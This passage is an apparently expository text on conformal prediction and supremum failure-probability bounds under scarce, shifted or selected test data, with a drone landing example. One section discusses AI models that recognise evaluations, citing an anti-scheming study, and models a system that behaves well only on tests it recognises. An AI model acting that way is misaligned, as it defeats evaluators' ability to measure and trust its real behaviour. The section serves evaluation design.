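Suppose the company made its 24 flights in four sessions of six, and remounted a sensor before each session. A badly mounted sensor makes every landing in the session fail, and this happens in 20% of sessions. The chance that all four test sessions are clean and the next session is bad is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. The company would then report 0.04 and the drone would fail, about twice as often as strong validity allows. The misaligned sensor in the earlier example did no harm because all 25 flights shared it, but here the next flight belongs to a new session.

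Hierarchical conformal prediction accounts for test flights being grouped into sessions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each of K sessions a weight of 1/(K + 1), splits that weight equally among the session's flights, and reserves the last 1/(K + 1) for the new session. With four sessions, the bound can't fall below 1/5, or 0.20, even if each session contains a hundred flights. With 24 flights on 24 separate days, it could be as low as 1/25, or 0.04.

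Mallick and colleagues extend the method to use the first few results from the new session. It uses half of these results to adjust the prediction and the rest as calibration tests. If the drone has made four flights in today's session, and the earlier sessions had six flights each, their formula lowers the minimum from 0.20 to 0.125. The sessions must be exchangeable, and the number of flights in a session must not depend on how well the drone performs. A company that ends a session early after a bad landing breaks the second condition.

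### Reweighting the tests

If only the mix of conditions differs between tests and use, the company can correct for it with *weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each set of conditions x receives a weight w(x), which is its probability density in use divided by its density in the tests. The weighted contour for the next flight is

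π_w(y) = (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over tests with scores at least s(x, y)) / (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all tests).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary contour. For the supremum bound, the company again replaces s(x, y) with s_A, the smallest score in the failure region.

Suppose the test programme scheduled one flight in strong wind for every 20 others, while service will have five for every 20 others. Strong wind then has a weight of 5 relative to other conditions. By chance, none of the 24 tests took place in strong wind, which happens in about 31% of such programmes. If the next flight is in strong wind, its own weight stays in the numerator however far away the failure region is. The least value of the bound is therefore

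w(x) / (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ)) = 5/(5 + 24) = 0.17,

up from 0.04 without weights.

The 25 landing records on unlabelled slips show why. Someone who knows that strong wind is much more common in service than in the tests would pick the slip that mentions it as the last flight, instead of guessing at random. The chance that this is correct is 5/29. A bound below 5/29 would make the flight seem more surprising than it is.

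For an ordinary flight after the same tests, the minimum is still 1/25. If one of the 24 tests had been in strong wind, the minimum would be 5/33 (0.15) for a flight in strong wind and 1/29 (0.034) for an ordinary one. The same proof as before shows that the weighted bound has strong validity, but the guarantee now averages over the conditions in service. A rare condition can therefore still be dangerous even when the guarantee holds, as is also true of the unweighted bound when there is no shift.

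The method requires the same conditions to produce the same distribution of outcomes in tests and in use. Worn motors and retrained software break this requirement. Every condition that occurs in use must also have had some chance of being tested. If the drone has to land in snow and the test programme excluded snow, the weight is infinite and the bound is 1, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence about landing in snow.

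### Where the weights come from

The company needs the weights only up to a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell test conditions from use conditions. If the classifier gives a set of conditions probability p of coming from use, the weight is p/(1 − p). Training the classifier takes many examples of conditions but no outcomes, so the company can use years of weather records without flying. But it has only 24 sets of test conditions to learn from, unless it can calculate the test density from its own schedule.

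The ratio is hard to estimate when x includes complex data such as a camera image. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for a simpler variable when the shift acts only through that variable. For example, if service differs from testing only in how often each season occurs, and images within each season follow the same distribution in both, the company can estimate the ratio from the seasons alone.

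They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they used a quarter of the data for calibration and simulated a shift by sampling some conditions more often. The average coverage of 90% prediction sets was:

| Situation | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary sets | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary sets | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
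| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The estimated weights did well here, but each split had about 375 calibration results. Even with that many, one of the two classifiers sometimes produced infinite weights, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities. With 24 tests, the estimates would be far less reliable. Barber and colleagues also note that if the weights are wrong, the method has no guarantee, even if the data were exchangeable and needed no weighting.

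Even correct weights reduce the effective number of tests, because a few heavily weighted tests dominate the result. A common rule of thumb for this number is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With 22 tests of weight 1 and two of weight 5, this gives 32²/72, or about 14, so the company has lost the equivalent of ten of its 24 flights.

If the company doesn't know the mix of conditions in service, it can try a range of possible mixes and report the worst result. Gray and colleagues do something similar for the plasma models. They describe the uncertain inputs with a *probability box*, a pair of upper and lower distribution functions that enclose every distribution under consideration. They then search a parametric family of distributions, apply the weights for each one and take the envelope of the results. For the drone, if strong wind could have any weight from 1 to 10 and none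 of the tests included it, the minimum for a flight in strong wind would be 10/34, or 0.29.

### Limiting the damage from an unknown shift

Barber and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't require knowing how use differs from the tests. They measure the difference with the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The company chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each test before seeing the data, and the next run has a weight of 1. Then

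P(next outcome in the set) ≥ 1 − α − (sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of runs and the same sequence with test i and the next run swapped. If the runs are independent and tᵢ is the distance between the distributions of test i and the next run, then dᵢ is at most 2tᵢ − tᵢ². The last term of the inequality is the most coverage that the set can lose. By the proof of strong validity, it is also the most that we must add to α when limiting the chance of a low bound followed by a failure.

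Suppose all 24 tests have equal weights and each differs from the next flight by 0.05. Each dᵢ is then at most 0.0975, and the loss is at most 24 × 0.0975 / 25, or 0.094. The 96% set therefore has at least an 86.6% chance of covering the next outcome, so the chance that the company reports 0.04 and the drone then fails is at most 0.134, more than three times the original limit.

Barber and colleagues also mention a simpler argument that gives a tighter limit in one common case. If the tests are independent draws from a single distribution and only the next flight comes from a different one, the loss can't exceed the distance between the two distributions, 0.05, so the limit is 0.09.

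The general inequality is more useful when the tests also differ from one another, as they do with wear. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. Suppose each flight moves the distribution by a fixed distance, and compare equal weights with weights that shrink by 20% per flight:

| Drift per flight | Weights | Smallest possible bound | Largest loss | Sum |
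|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Equal | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | Shrinking | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | Equal | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | Shrinking | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the chance that the company reports its smallest possible bound and the drone then fails. For slow drift, the shrinking weights raise this limit, because they leave the equivalent of only about four tests. For fast drift they lower it, but the resulting limit of 0.34 is still too high to be of much use.

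Discarding the earlier tests is better after a repair. If the repair came before the last 10 flights, those flights alone give a minimum of 1/11 with no loss, provided the company didn't use the results to decide when to stop testing. Keeping all 24 flights with equal weights could cause a loss of up to 14/25.

The published evidence for the weights comes from much larger samples. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 3,444 past records. Ordinary 90% prediction sets covered 85.2% of outcomes, and weights that shrank by 1% for each record further back in time raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the records into random order, the ordinary sets covered 89.9%, confirming that changes over time caused the shortfall.

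Another way to handle drift is to raise or lower the error level after each outcome, depending on whether the last prediction set contained that outcome. Nguyen and colleagues note that this adaptive method is valid without assumptions about the data. But the guarantee concerns the share of misses over a long sequence, and for a drone some of those misses could be crashes.

Barber and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage depends only on how the distribution of the scores changes. Service flights may have different payloads, pads and lighting from the tests, but these differences don't matter if the prediction errors have the same distribution. However, nobody can measure how far the service distribution is from the test distribution without results from service. Barber and colleagues write that using the method implicitly assumes the loss is small, and that no method can guarantee coverage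 without further assumptions if the next case bears no resemblance to the earlier ones.

### Tests that are only partly representative

An added loss of even 0.01 is serious if the target is 0.001. For independent runs, Barber and colleagues prove an alternative that multiplies α instead of adding to it. Suppose each test is a genuine sample of use with probability 1 − ε and comes from any other distribution otherwise. The next outcome then falls outside the prediction set with a probability of at most

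α / (1 − ε).

If a quarter of the test flights are special manoeuvres that never occur in service, a bound of 0.04 on the failure probability in testing guarantees only a bound of 0.04/0.75, or 0.053, in service. This is a small increase given that a quarter of the tests do not represent real use.

The result still holds if the tests include conditions that never occur in use, but not if use includes conditions that the tests could not have. If 1% of service flights take place in snow and no test flight could have, ε is 1 and the formula gives no limit. The additive version still works and adds 0.01 to the limit. It also covers an adversary who can interfere with at most 1% of flights, although it would be hard to know that an adversary will not interfere with more.

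### Systems that recognise a test

Some AI systems can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI in which researchers trained language models to read and reason about rules against covert misbehaviour before acting. According to OpenAI, covert actions by its o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across the tests. But both organisations warn that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations complicates the results. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

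Whether a rate of 20.6% matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises tests at random, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Then ε is 0.206, and a bound of 0.04 guarantees only 0.04/0.794, or about 0.050, which would be a small loss.

Recognition is probably not random, however. The features of a scenario that tempt a model to misbehave may also make the scenario look artificial. Suppose a model would misbehave on 10% of tasks in use, but in an evaluation it recognises exactly those tasks as tests and behaves well on them. Recognising 10% of the tasks is then enough for it to pass every test, so 24 tests always give a bound of 0.04, although its failure rate in use is 0.10.

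Reweighting can't fix this, because the same task leads to different behaviour in tests and in use. Discarding the recognised tests doesn't help either, since the remaining tasks are the ones on which the model would have behaved well anyway. A safer rule is to count every recognised test as a failure. If the model recognises 5 of 24 tests and passes the rest, the bound is 6/25, or 0.24. But this works only if the developer can tell which tests the model recognised. OpenAI notes that the study's results rely on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. If a model recognises a test without writing this down, the developer will count the test as an ordinary success.

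### Widening the prediction away from the data

All of these corrections need some overlap between tests and use. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, propose a method for conditions outside the range of the data. It starts with any model that predicts a distribution or a probability box, and widens the prediction as conditions become less familiar:

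1. Measure how far each set of conditions lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread of each input and the correlations between them.
2. For a selection of known cases, measure the discrepancy between the prediction and the outcome.
3. Fit an upper and a lower curve that enclose these discrepancies as a function of distance.
4. For a new case inside the range of the training data, allow a discrepancy halfway between the curves. Outside that range, allow the upper curve's value.
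5. Report the probability box that encloses every distribution within the allowed discrepancy of the original prediction.

In the last step, the discrepancy is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the drone's model predicts a landing at exactly 0.8 m. The failure region starts at 3.0 m, so probability has to move 2.2 m to reach it. If the allowed discrepancy is 0.1 m, at most 0.1/2.2, or 4.5%, of the probability can reach the failure region. If unfamiliar conditions raise the allowed discrepancy to 0.5 m, this upper probability of failure rises to 23%, and at 2.2 m or more it is 100%.

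Chen and Ferson first tried the method on a cubic curve with random noise. They trained on 40 points between −4 and 4 and made predictions from −8 to 8. The probability boxes enclosed all the observations, including those far outside the training range. They then used eight standard datasets, including data on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, and held out the cases furthest from the centre. Over 20 repetitions, the boxes covered 100% of outcomes on average in every dataset, both inside and outside the training range.

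This perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the boxes were often extremely wide. Chen and Ferson measured the area between the upper and lower distribution functions and divided it by the range that holds the middle 90% of outcomes. Outside the training range, this ratio averaged 1.2 for the dataset with the narrowest boxes, 13 for concrete and 242 for ship propulsion. The propulsion boxes were almost as wide inside the training range, where the ratio averaged 235. An ensemble of neural networks, one of the two simpler methods in the comparison, also covered all the outcomes outside the training range in five of the eight datasets.

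Chen and Ferson say their predictions remain valid under distributional shift, but outside the data they observed this only in their experiments and did not prove it. The curves in step 3 have a statistical guarantee for new cases like the ones that produced them. Beyond those cases, the method assumes that the discrepancy keeps following the upper curve and depends only on the measured distance. For example, if that distance is based only on wind and payload, a landing on an ice-covered pad might be measured as close to the test data, even though the drone could slide off.

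### Can 24 results reveal a problem?

The company can check its own results for signs of change. Suppose a worn motor starts causing errors larger than any normal error after the 12th flight. A simple check raises an alarm if the four largest errors all come from the last 12 flights. For exchangeable results without ties, the chance of a false alarm is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.047.

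If the worn motor causes such an error on 10% of the later flights, the check detects it only about 16% of the time. At 30% of flights, the check detects it 65% of the time. The check would therefore usually miss a change large enough to make the drone unacceptable. A general increase in the errors is also hard to detect. If the increase is half of the normal variation between flights, a standard comparison of the first and last 12 flights detects it about a third of the time.

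These checks only compare the tests with one another. If the 24 tests are consistent with one another but differ from real use, no calculation on their results can reveal the difference, and the chance of an alarm is the false alarm rate of 4.7%. Barber and colleagues leave open whether some adaptive method could determine from a particular data set that coverage is likely to fail. No method can do so for this kind of shift if it has only the test results.

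Comparing test conditions with service conditions is more promising, because the company can get records of service conditions cheaply. If strong wind occurs on 20% of service flights, a random sample of 24 flights would miss it only 0.5% of the time, so its absence from the tests is strong evidence that they don't resemble service. If strong wind occurs on only 5% of service flights, a random sample would miss it 29% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence.

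### Is an argument for similarity enough?

The company can't verify exchangeability, so it has to argue for it. One reason to accept such an argument is that the alternatives need one too. The Clopper–Pearson bound makes stronger assumptions and still requires the next flight to resemble the tests. A reviewer can challenge exchangeability on specific points, such as who chose the weather, whether the software changed and how many sessions there were. The company can prepare for these questions by sampling the weather at random and spreading the flights over many days. It can also allow for a small mismatch. If the engineers can defend a total variation distance of at most 0.02 between service and otherwise consistent tests, the limit rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

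The main objection is that the figure of 0.02 is a claim about rare failures. Suppose a certain kind of fog occurs on 2% of service flights, never occurred in the tests, and always makes the drone crash. That fog alone would account for the entire 0.02. To defend the figure, the engineers must already have reason to believe that failures from causes absent from the tests occur on at most 2% of service flights, and the 24 test flights can't provide that reason.

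This objection seems decisive when the target is very low. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the engineers would have to argue for similarity to within 1 in 10,000, and almost all of the evidence for safety would come from that argument rather than the tests. The objection is also hard to answer when an adversary chooses the conditions or the system may recognise a test. A good argument for similarity is much more plausible for a drone with frozen software, randomly sampled weather and a target of several per cent. The company should then report the 0.04 and the 0.02 separately, so that a regulator who doubts the engineers can substitute a larger allowance.

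## Must the failure region be fixed before testing?

In every calculation so far, the company chose the drone's failure region (all landings 3.0 m or more from the centre) before the first test flight. In practice, people often set such limits after testing. An engineer may notice that a landing 2.8 m from the centre bends the landing gear, or a regulator may propose a new limit after seeing the results.

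Whether the failure region must be fixed before testing depends on what the company wants to claim. It might claim that the region's true probability is at most 0.117, the Clopper–Pearson bound after 24 clean tests. That bound is valid only if nobody used the test results to choose the region. For example, someone could choose the region after testing so that it contains every possible distance except the 24 at which the drone landed. No test landed in this region, so the formula gives 0.117. But the next landing will almost certainly differ from all 24, if only by a fraction of a millimetre, so the region's true probability is 1.

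The supremum bound avoids this mistake. The region contains distances right next to the model's prediction, where the contour is 1, so the region's bound is also 1.

### Why the supremum bound allows a late choice

The proof of strong validity didn't depend on who chose the region or when. If the next outcome y lies in any region with a bound of at most α, then π(y) is also at most α, and the coverage guarantee limits the chance of that to α. So

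P(some region that contains the next outcome has a bound of at most α) = P(π(y) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The first two probabilities are equal because one of the regions containing y is the region with y alone, and its bound is π(y).

Cella and Martin call this property *uniform validity*. Strong validity gives a separate guarantee for each region, so a different 4% of campaigns could go wrong for each one, and someone who picked the region after seeing the results could exploit this. Under uniform validity, at most 4% of campaigns go wrong for even one region. Cella and Martin give the example of a gambler whose opponents can see the data before deciding which bets to propose.

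Some strongly valid methods lack this property. One is the earlier rule for independent flights, which reports 0.015 if none of the 24 tests landed in the region and 1 otherwise. It is strongly valid for any region fixed in advance. But if the region is chosen after the tests to include every distance except the 24 observed, the rule reports 0.015 even though the next landing falls in the region. Cella and Martin suspect that only possibility measures can be uniformly valid, but they don't have a proof.

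The guarantee holds even for a failure region chosen after the next flight. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 m, the drone lands at 2.7 m, and investigators decide from the damage that the limit should have been 2.7 m. The company flew because the bound for a limit of 3.0 m was 0.04. The guarantee for the corrected region applies to the bound for 2.7 m, which was 0.08, rather than to the 0.04 the company used.

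### Choosing the score after the tests

The score, however, must be fixed before testing. Suppose a drone always crashes on landing, and the company tests it on 24 flights, each at a slightly different wind speed. After the tests, the company defines a score that is 1 for a failed landing at any other wind speed and 0 for everything else. All 24 calibration scores are then 0, while a failure at a new wind speed would score 1. The resulting bound on the failure probability is 1/25 = 0.04, although the true probability is 1.

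Even choosing among sensible scores can lower coverage. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, simulated an analyst who has 200 trained models and keeps the one with the narrowest 90% prediction sets. In four of the simulations, the score was the error divided by an estimate of its typical size. With 50 calibration results, the chosen sets in these four covered the next outcome only 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of data. With 600 results, coverage was 88% to 89%. Choosing between only two models, with 100 results, lowered coverage by about one percentage point.

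The simplest remedy is to multiply the lowest bound by the number of scores considered. With five scores and a lowest bound of 0.04, the company would report 0.20. It could instead use 12 flights to choose the score and the other 12 for calibration, which raises the smallest reportable bound to 1/13, or 0.077.

Liang and colleagues propose a method that uses all the data both to choose the model and to calibrate it. As in full conformal prediction, the analyst adds each candidate outcome y to the calibration results, then chooses the best model using all n + 1 results and checks whether y lies in that model's set. This treats the next run like the others, so the coverage guarantee holds again. In the same four simulations, with 50 results, these sets were on average 3% to 10% wider than those of the best single model, compared with 17% to 26% for splitting the data in half. In some other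 cases they were narrower than the best single model's.

The method may choose different models at different levels α, so the sets need not nest, which complicates a safety bound. To get a single contour, the company would need to choose the model by a rule that doesn't depend on α, such as the smallest average error over all 25 flights.

The company can safely let the next flight's conditions determine the score, for example by deciding before testing to use one model in calm air and another in gusts. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows how to calibrate such a choice when the scores have different scales. The analyst applies the same rule to each calibration run, replaces the run's score with its rank under the model the rule picked, and calibrates on these ranks. The rule may use the conditions but not the calibration results.

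### Picking the lowest of 20 bounds

Suppose an operator has one landing site and flies only if the site's bound is 0.04. Strong validity already covers this policy. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) makes the same point about prediction sets for a single candidate. The difficulty arises when there are several candidates.

Now suppose the operator has 20 sites and flies to the one with the lowest bound, breaking ties by the shortest predicted distance. At 3% of sites, a reflective roof causes the model to predict a landing 0.2 m from the centre, but the drone lands 10 m away. At all other sites, the model predicts a distance of at least 0.5 m and the drone lands safely.

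The chance that none of the 24 test flights used a reflective site is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. If none did, the bound at every reflective site is 0.04. For one randomly chosen site, the chance of clean tests followed by a failure is 0.48 × 0.03, or about 0.014, which is well within the guarantee. But the operator picks a reflective site whenever the 20 sites include one, and the chance of that is 46%. The chance that the operator sees a bound of 0.04 and the drone fails is therefore 0.48 × 0.46, or about 0.22.

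The bound for each site was correct on its own, but by searching for the lowest one, the operator favored sites where the model was most overoptimistic. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset in which this effect was even larger. Of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active, more than 30% were wrong, although their nominal error rate was 1%.

Multiplying the lowest reported bound, 0.04, by 20 gives a limit of 0.80. If the 24 tests and the 20 potential landings are all exchangeable, the earlier formula for several future runs gives a better limit of 20/44, or 0.45, for the same reported bound. Both limits are too high to be much help to the operator.

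A better solution is to make the selection part of the test. On each test flight, the company draws 20 candidate sites at random and flies to the one with the shortest predicted distance. The next flight, selected in the same way, is then exchangeable with the tests. In this example, 46% of test flights would go to reflective sites and fail, so the problem would be obvious.

If the company has already tested at random sites, Jin and Ren's method can calibrate the selected site using only the test flights that would also have been selected. Here, a flight qualifies if its predicted distance is shorter than those of all 19 sites the operator rejected. On average, only about two of the 24 flights qualify, and two flights can't give a bound below 1/3. However, the guarantee applies specifically to selected sites, which makes it stronger than the usual marginal guarantee.

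An operator who wants a list of acceptable sites can use the method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022), which limits the expected share of bad choices on a shortlist by comparing the p-values with a threshold from multiple testing. If the limit is 20% and there are 20 sites, every site on a shortlist of k must have a bound of at most 0.01 × k. Since no bound can be below 0.04, the shortlist must either be empty or contain at least four sites. The operator could then pick from it at random, with at most a 20% chance of picking a site where the drone would fail. That limit may not hold if the operator picks the site with the lowest bound, because this brings back the original problem.

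Choosing among systems has a similar effect. Suppose a company builds ten drone designs, each of which fails on 8% of flights, and tests each design 24 times. The chance that at least one design passes all its tests is 77%. If one does, the company reports 0.04 for that design. The chance that the company reports 0.04 and the design's next flight fails is 0.77 × 0.08, or about 0.06, which is more than 0.04. An AI developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest bound has the same problem. In both cases, new tests of only the chosen design or model would restore the guarantee.

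### When the limit itself is uncertain

The engineers may not know exactly where failure begins. If the pad's safe radius lies somewhere between 2.7 m and 3.0 m, the company should treat every landing at 2.7 m or beyond as a failure. The true failure region lies inside this larger one, and a larger region can never have a smaller supremum bound. The cost of this caution depends on the predicted distance:

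| Predicted distance (m) | Bound for a limit of 3.0 m | Bound for a limit of 2.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The change also affects the simple count of failures. The worst test flight came down at 2.7 m, so one of the 24 tests failed under the cautious limit, and the Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 0.117 to 0.183.

The engineers might object that a radius close to 2.7 m is unlikely. Suppose they are 95% sure that it is at least 2.9 m. For a predicted distance of 1.2 m, the company could use the bound for 2.9 m, which is 0.08, and add 0.05 for the chance that the engineers are wrong. The total, 0.13, is slightly worse than the bound of 0.12 from assuming 2.7 m.

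### Failure modes with separate contours

The maximum rule doesn't help a company that scores landing distance and battery temperature separately, because separate scores produce two contours, each with its own chance of being wrong.

The safe procedure is to divide α between the modes before testing. With an equal split, the company rules out failure at level α only if both bounds are at most α/2, so the combined bound is twice the larger of the two. If the distance bound is 0.08 and the temperature bound is 0.04, the combined bound is 0.16. If the company had assigned two-thirds of α to distance beforehand, it would be 0.12.

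Adding the two bounds after the tests also gives 0.12 here, but this is not quite strongly valid because the results then determine how α is split. Suppose that of 25 flights in random order, two fail by distance and two by temperature. If the last flight is one of these four, the bound for its failure mode could be 0.08 and the other bound 0.04. The probability that the company reports 0.12 and then sees a failure would be 4/25, or 0.16.

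Könecke, Schneider and Hanss (2025), in *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*, combine m separate contours with the formula

1 − (1 − smallest contour value)ᵐ.

They note that the plain minimum is not always consistent with the underlying probabilities. For the drone, the formula gives 1 − 0.92², or 0.154, barely below the 0.16 from simple multiplication. For ten modes, each with a bound of 0.04, it gives 0.34 instead of 0.40. But they present the formula for combining independent analyses, and two contours from the same 24 flights are not independent, so simple multiplication is safer.

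Combining the scores is usually better. Before testing, the company could divide each error by its typical size, say 0.5 m for distance and 4 °C for temperature, and use the larger ratio as the score. Suppose the nearest failure by distance is 2.2 m from the prediction and the nearest failure by temperature is 20 °C away. The ratios are 4.4 and 5, so the smallest score in the failure region is 4.4. Only the flight with an error of 2.30 m has a distance ratio that large. If no flight has a temperature ratio that large, the bound is 0.08, half of what the separate contours gave. The drawback is that a harmless temperature error can raise the bound for a flight whose only danger is landing too far out.

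### Failures that nobody has defined or measured

Uniform validity lets the company choose any region of outcomes, provided it recorded those outcomes. If it measured only landing distance, it has no evidence about whether the drone's radio interferes with a nearby hospital. A drone that landed at 0.3 m may or may not have caused interference, so the only available upper bound on the probability of interference is 1. Similarly, tests that score a language model's factual errors give no bound below 1 on how often it reveals private data.

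If the company kept full recordings of the flights, it could score them later for the new failure. The engineer who defines the score must not have seen the recordings, because the guarantee would not hold for a score designed around them.

Another option is to include a general category from the start, such as "the pilot reported something unexpected". After 24 flights without such a report, the bound on the probability of one is 0.04. But this bound covers only reports, and a pilot can't report a fault that nobody on the ground can notice.

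### When an expensive simulator defines the region

Structural engineers often describe failure with a *limit-state function* g(x). *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) defines conditions x as safe if g(x) is above 0 and as leading to failure if g(x) is 0 or less. For the drone, g(x) could be 3.0 minus the landing distance in a detailed simulation. The failure region is now a set of conditions, and the failure probability is the chance that random conditions fall in it.

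If each simulation takes hours, running the thousands needed to map this region is impractical. Engineers instead train a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of g, and use *active learning*, where they use the current surrogate to help choose which conditions to simulate next.

Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C²*, add conformal prediction to a well-known method of this kind. Their procedure is:

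1. Draw 10,000 sets of conditions from the distribution expected in use, and run the simulator on 20 of them.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives a predicted value of g and a standard deviation for any conditions.
3. Predict each simulated result from the others, and divide the error by the predicted standard deviation to get a score.
4. Use these scores to put an interval around g at each of the 10,000 points.
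5. Find the points whose interval contains 0, since these could be safe or unsafe. Simulate the one with the widest interval, and return to step 2.

At each stage, the share of points whose whole interval is at or below 0 gives a lower estimate of the failure probability. The share whose interval includes any value at or below 0 gives an upper estimate, which counts every doubtful point as a failure, as the company did with the uncertain pad radius. If 40 points are clearly failures and 12 more are doubtful, the estimates are 0.0040 and 0.0052. The loop stops when the gap is at most 0.001, or ten points. The labels "upper" and "lower" are reversed in the paper's printed equations, so code based on them needs the labels swapped to keep the loop from stopping immediately.

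There are two versions of the interval. With the error level set to 10%, the narrower version has a theoretical guarantee of only 80% coverage, while the wider one has 90%. Jaber and colleagues compared both with two older rules, called U and EFF, which rely on the Gaussian process's own standard deviations. They ran each method 50 times on four problems with known answers. The table gives the median error in the failure probability, with the median number of simulator runs in brackets:

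| Problem | True value | U | EFF | Narrower intervals | Wider intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch system, easier | 0.00446 | −0.2% (59) | +2.0% (51) | +0.9% (58) | +0.9% (66) |
| Four-branch system, harder | 0.00223 | −8.1% (47) | −3.6% (47) | −3.6% (47) | −5.8% (53) |
| Modified Rastrigin function | 0.0730 | −25.7% (409) | +0.7% (564) | +0.6% (525) | −0.3% (541) |
| Oscillator with six inputs | 0.0390 | −1.7% (118) | +5.5% (32) | −1.5% (99) | −1.5% (105) |

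The conformal versions were the most consistent. The Rastrigin function has several separate failure regions, and the U rule stopped before finding them all. EFF stopped too early on the oscillator. Jaber and colleagues say their method matched or beat the U rule on every problem, but U was slightly more accurate on the easier four-branch system.

They also call the two estimates "certified" bounds, which seems too strong. Coverage of 90% allows the true g to lie outside the interval at 10% of points. If those points include failures that the surrogate classifies as safe, the upper estimate misses them. In general,

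failure probability ≤ upper estimate + share of points outside their intervals.

For the easier four-branch system, only 0.45% of points are failures, so all of them could fall within a 10% allowance. Lowering the allowance to 0.1% would take at least 999 simulator runs, for the same reason that 24 tests can't support a bound below 0.04. The estimates in the table were good because the surrogate was accurate near the boundary, which the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure.

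### Are actively chosen points still exchangeable?

The guarantee also assumes that the simulated points are exchangeable with the population of 10,000. The first 20 are, but the loop picks each later point because its interval is unusually wide. By the end, most of the simulated points may come from the hardest parts of the population.

Jaber and colleagues acknowledge this and connect it with feedback covariate shift, in which earlier results influence later conditions. On the oscillator, coverage of the narrower intervals fell from near 90% to about 80% as the loop concentrated on the failure boundary, which they think could be a sign of the problem. On the Rastrigin function, the same intervals ended with 99.8% coverage, so the effect can be in either direction. The wider intervals ended between 88.6% and 96.9%. Coverage could be checked only because the test functions have known answers.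 With a simulator that takes a lot of computation to run, nobody could calculate it over all 10,000 points.

Weighting might correct the shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) derives weights for a single round, in which a designer uses the data to choose the next input. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the approach to repeated rounds, as in active learning. Jaber and colleagues leave such a correction to future work. Weighting may be difficult in their loop because the weights depend on how likely each input was to be chosen, and a loop that always chooses the input with the widest interval gives every input a probability of 0 or 1. Choosing partly at random would make the weights easier to define.

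A simpler solution is to reserve some simulator runs for randomly drawn conditions that the loop never uses. Once the loop has finished, the surrogate no longer changes, so these runs can serve as ordinary calibration tests, however the loop chose its own points. Jaber and colleagues suggest using a held-out set to check coverage. With 24 reserved runs, the split conformal guarantee holds for the next random conditions, but only at error levels of 4% or more. The oscillator fails in 3.9% of conditions, so even the lowest of these error levels is about as large as the failure probability.

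## What have applications with scarce data shown?

Engineers have used conformal prediction with small calibration sets to warn drivers, monitor drones and predict fluid flow. The guarantees held on average in these studies, but none of the studies calculated a supremum bound over a region of outcomes. Fusion researchers have suggested calculating one for a real engineering problem.

### A proposal from fusion research

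In a 2023 poster, Gray and colleagues at the UK Atomic Energy Authority studied micro-tearing modes, small instabilities that make it harder for a fusion machine to confine its plasma. They had a database of about 3,000 simulations, which took an average of more than 300 processor hours each. They trained fast models to predict whether the instability occurs and, if so, its frequency and growth rate. They used 2,000 simulations for training, 500 for calibration and 500 for validation.

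The poster illustrates the effect of calibration with plots and reports no failure probability. It suggests that the nested prediction sets "could" be used to evaluate one, with the formula

P(U_f) = sup π(x) over all x in U_f,

where U_f is the failure region. For the plasma, this region might contain all growth rates above some limit. With 500 calibration simulations, the smallest reportable bound would be 1/501, or 0.002, at a cost of about 170,000 processor hours.

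The equals sign is a mistake because the supremum is an upper value, not the probability itself. For the drone flight with a predicted distance of 0.8 m, the supremum is 0.08 over the failure region and 1 over the safe landings, which would add up to 1.08 if both were probabilities. The true failure probability can even be above the supremum, as the drone's lucky test campaigns showed.

The poster's regression score probably contains an error and should be checked before reuse. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution, the printed score is 2F(y) for outcomes below the prediction and 1 − 2F(y) for outcomes above it, so it drops from about 1 just below the prediction to about 0 just above it. The second formula should probably be 2 − 2F(y), which makes the two sides match. With that correction, a smaller score means worse agreement, so the code has to reverse the usual order.

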